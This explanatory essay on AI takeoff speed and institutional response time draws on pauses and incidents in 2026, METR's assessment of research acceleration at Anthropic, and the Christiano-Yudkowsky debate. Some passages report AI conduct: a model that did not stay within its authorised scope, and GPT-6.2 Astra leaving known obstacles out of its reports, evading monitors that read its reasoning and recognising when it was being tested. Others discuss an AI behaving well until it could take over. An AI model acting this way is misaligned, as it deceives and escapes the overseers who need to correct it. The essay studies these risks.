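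Companies sometimes acted within days of noticing a problem. By September 25, OpenAI had announced a broad pause covering other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and it gave an incident on September 20 as the reason. In August it had announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

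None of this delayed OpenAI's releases for long. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the news about its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had released at the "High" level of its scale for AI self-improvement, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Seven weeks may have been enough to fix a specific fault, but it is very little time for outsiders to check the fix, since METR needs at least one or two weeks just to measure a model's time horizon. By September, METR had published no time horizons for several of that year's major models.

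Thresholds that companies set in advance are supposed to save time, but people can be late to recognise that a model has crossed one. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on July 15, were already past it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so the delay probably did no harm this time.

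Governments took between a few weeks and several years. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Seventeen days later President Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Binding rules took much longer:

- New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which gives developers of the most powerful models safety duties, in June 2025. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. At one doubling every four months, the time horizon grows about 25 times in between.
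- The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT existed. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Some of this time is due to disagreement rather than slowness. The EU chose to postpone its rules. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. More warning would help governments that are working on a response much more than those that don't want to respond.

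### What could slow a fast learner

People would have more time to respond if something outside their control slowed AI down. The need for physical experiments, computing power or human review could do this, unless greater intelligence removes the obstacle.

Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments more easily than their length. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten one-year trials, one after another. A better researcher might choose three more informative trials and run them at the same time, but the work would still take a year. The same need for observations limited what a machine could infer about gravity from a falling apple. Waiting for experiments slows medicine and manufacturing but hardly slows AI research, where most experiments are programs running on computers. AI could therefore improve quickly at AI research while its effects on the physical world lagged behind.

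Computing power is a stronger constraint on AI research, though cleverness partly overcomes it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. But researchers found those savings by running experiments on a growing supply of chips. If good ideas can replace experiments, a smarter system needs fewer chips, and economists would call ideas and computing power substitutes. They would call them complements if every idea has to be tested before anyone knows whether it works, because even a thousand good ideas would then have to wait for the same machines. The evidence doesn't yet settle which description fits AI research.

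OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) surveyed researchers on what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers suggest that the agents were valuable, but that the typical researcher would not have given up most of their team's computing power or staff for them.

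Human review is the easiest constraint on AI progress to remove, since a company in a hurry can approve work that nobody has read. According to a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, up from 0.5. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only checking that work would have about 84 minutes for each agent day. Greater intelligence reduces the need for review, because more capable models may make fewer mistakes and AI can check other AI's work. But it can also make review less reliable. According to Mowshowitz's account of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

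Any step that stays slow limits the whole process. If a share f of the work continues at the old speed and the rest becomes s times faster, the overall gain is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it ten times faster makes the research about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding could only double the speed. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used a similar model to argue that Anthropic's researchers gain less from AI than the amount of code they produce implies, though some of his colleagues disagree. The limit disappears if AI also takes over the other half of the work, which includes choosing what to try.

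### Whether AI research has begun to speed itself up

If AI systems do more of the research into improving AI, each generation may arrive sooner than the last. The doubling time would then shrink during the delay, and the formula above would underestimate the delay's effect.

Amodei wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that this process "is starting to happen across the industry". In the same month more than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, published a paper on the danger that progress could become uncontrollable. The Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported the researchers' estimate, based on extrapolations they called tentative, that by mid-2028 AI might be able to carry out research projects lasting months. Anthropic's figures on how much its models can speed up training code were consistent with this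 trend, but they covered one narrow task.

Anthropic itself was more cautious. In a report published in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The company's private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a speedup of more than two times plausible.

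METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with access to unreleased models and internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supersedes the August statement. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

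These results have several weaknesses:

- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so nobody else can check the conclusion. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster.
- The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's own tracking of the best models shows 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024, which is a much smaller rise.
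- The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports both caveats. It adds that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but had no confidence in that conclusion, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher estimate, saying the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. By the formula for slow steps, a person can do her own tasks 12 times faster while the company as a whole gains much less.

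Even a real doubling wouldn't prove that AI research can keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues worked out what that would require. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Let *a* be the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to the quality of existing algorithms, *b* the elasticity of AI ability with respect to that quality, and *c* the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to AI ability. With the number of researchers and chips held fixed, progress accelerates by itself only if

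a + b × c > 1

For progress to speed up, a 1% improvement in algorithms has to make discoveries arrive more than 1% faster. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1 because the easiest discoveries come first. If *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, the total is 0.7, so progress gradually slows unless people add researchers or chips. If *c* doubled to 1.6, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up.

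Their condition for a self-sustaining loop is that each extra point of ability on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate a gain of about 9% a point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. At 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by about 3.3 in a year, and a 15% gain multiplies it by about 7. They therefore think the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, but they find that it has been getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon be strong enough. The calculation is rough and depends on what engineers say about their own productivity.

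METR's finding and this one are compatible. AI can double the pace of research once without causing a second doubling, and developers keep adding chips and staff, so the pace can rise even when the feedback loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration on its own. The pace matters to people who have to respond, whatever its cause. If the horizon doubled every two months instead of every four, it would grow 64-fold during a one-year delay rather than 8-fold.

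Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI does in real research. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours at an 80% success rate. Naam uses records of how AI companies use their own agents to calculate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google. He also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted.

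He is right about the level, but his conclusion about slow growth depends on the 80% success rate. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so at a low success rate, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

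In the same figures, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI's researchers told the company that people had supplied most of the main ideas behind its latest models. Hanson's argument about breadth applies here on a smaller scale, since a system can excel at many parts of AI research and still depend on people for the rest.

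### Whether gradual progress gives warning

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led work on language models at OpenAI, has long been the best-known defender of the view that AI progress will be gradual. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* proposed a test of that view. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Growth would then average about 19% a year, several times faster than anything in modern history, before it reached 100%. If he is right, people will have several years of obvious change before the fastest part begins.

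He argues that valuable technologies tend to improve in small steps, because many people work on them and somebody has already made the easy improvements. Sudden leaps happen mainly in areas where few people are working. An AI that could do half of a scientist's job would be worth a lot of money, so companies would build and sell it before anyone built one that could do the whole job.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in late 2021, when EfficientZero appeared. Yudkowsky saw its ability to learn Atari games from two hours of practice as a leap that Christiano's view ruled out. Christiano answered that sample efficiency on this test had improved roughly fourfold, then twofold, then perhaps fourfold again in successive years, and that very few researchers had been working on it. He would have been much more surprised by such a jump in a crowded field. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive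 advance might also come from a neglected field, since civilisation often fails to invest in promising research. He asked whether Christiano's case depended on powerful AI being developed through the most profitable technology of the day, and Christiano agreed that it depended on something like that.

Christiano has been right on this point so far. Language models are the most crowded and expensive field in AI, and they have improved through a long series of releases. But steady progress can be quick. Progress with a four-month doubling time looks smooth on a graph, yet each doubling takes less time than almost any legislature needs to act.

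Yudkowsky also doubted that people would see the warnings or make good use of them. An AI that understood its operators could stop it would have a reason to behave well until it was confident of winning, so people might notice nothing until it was too late. The agents in the 2026 incidents hid less successfully, and their operators eventually found out. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Covid-19 had killed about 600,000 Americans by the time he made this argument and had changed the country's institutions very little. The response in 2026 was somewhat better than he expected, since the incidents led to real pauses and to talks between governments, though not to binding limits on the pace of development.

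METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect much faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for an AI that outperforms people at all of AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and calls for a pause until safety and security are much better. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some are too large. He puts the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says any plan should also work if it arrives later.
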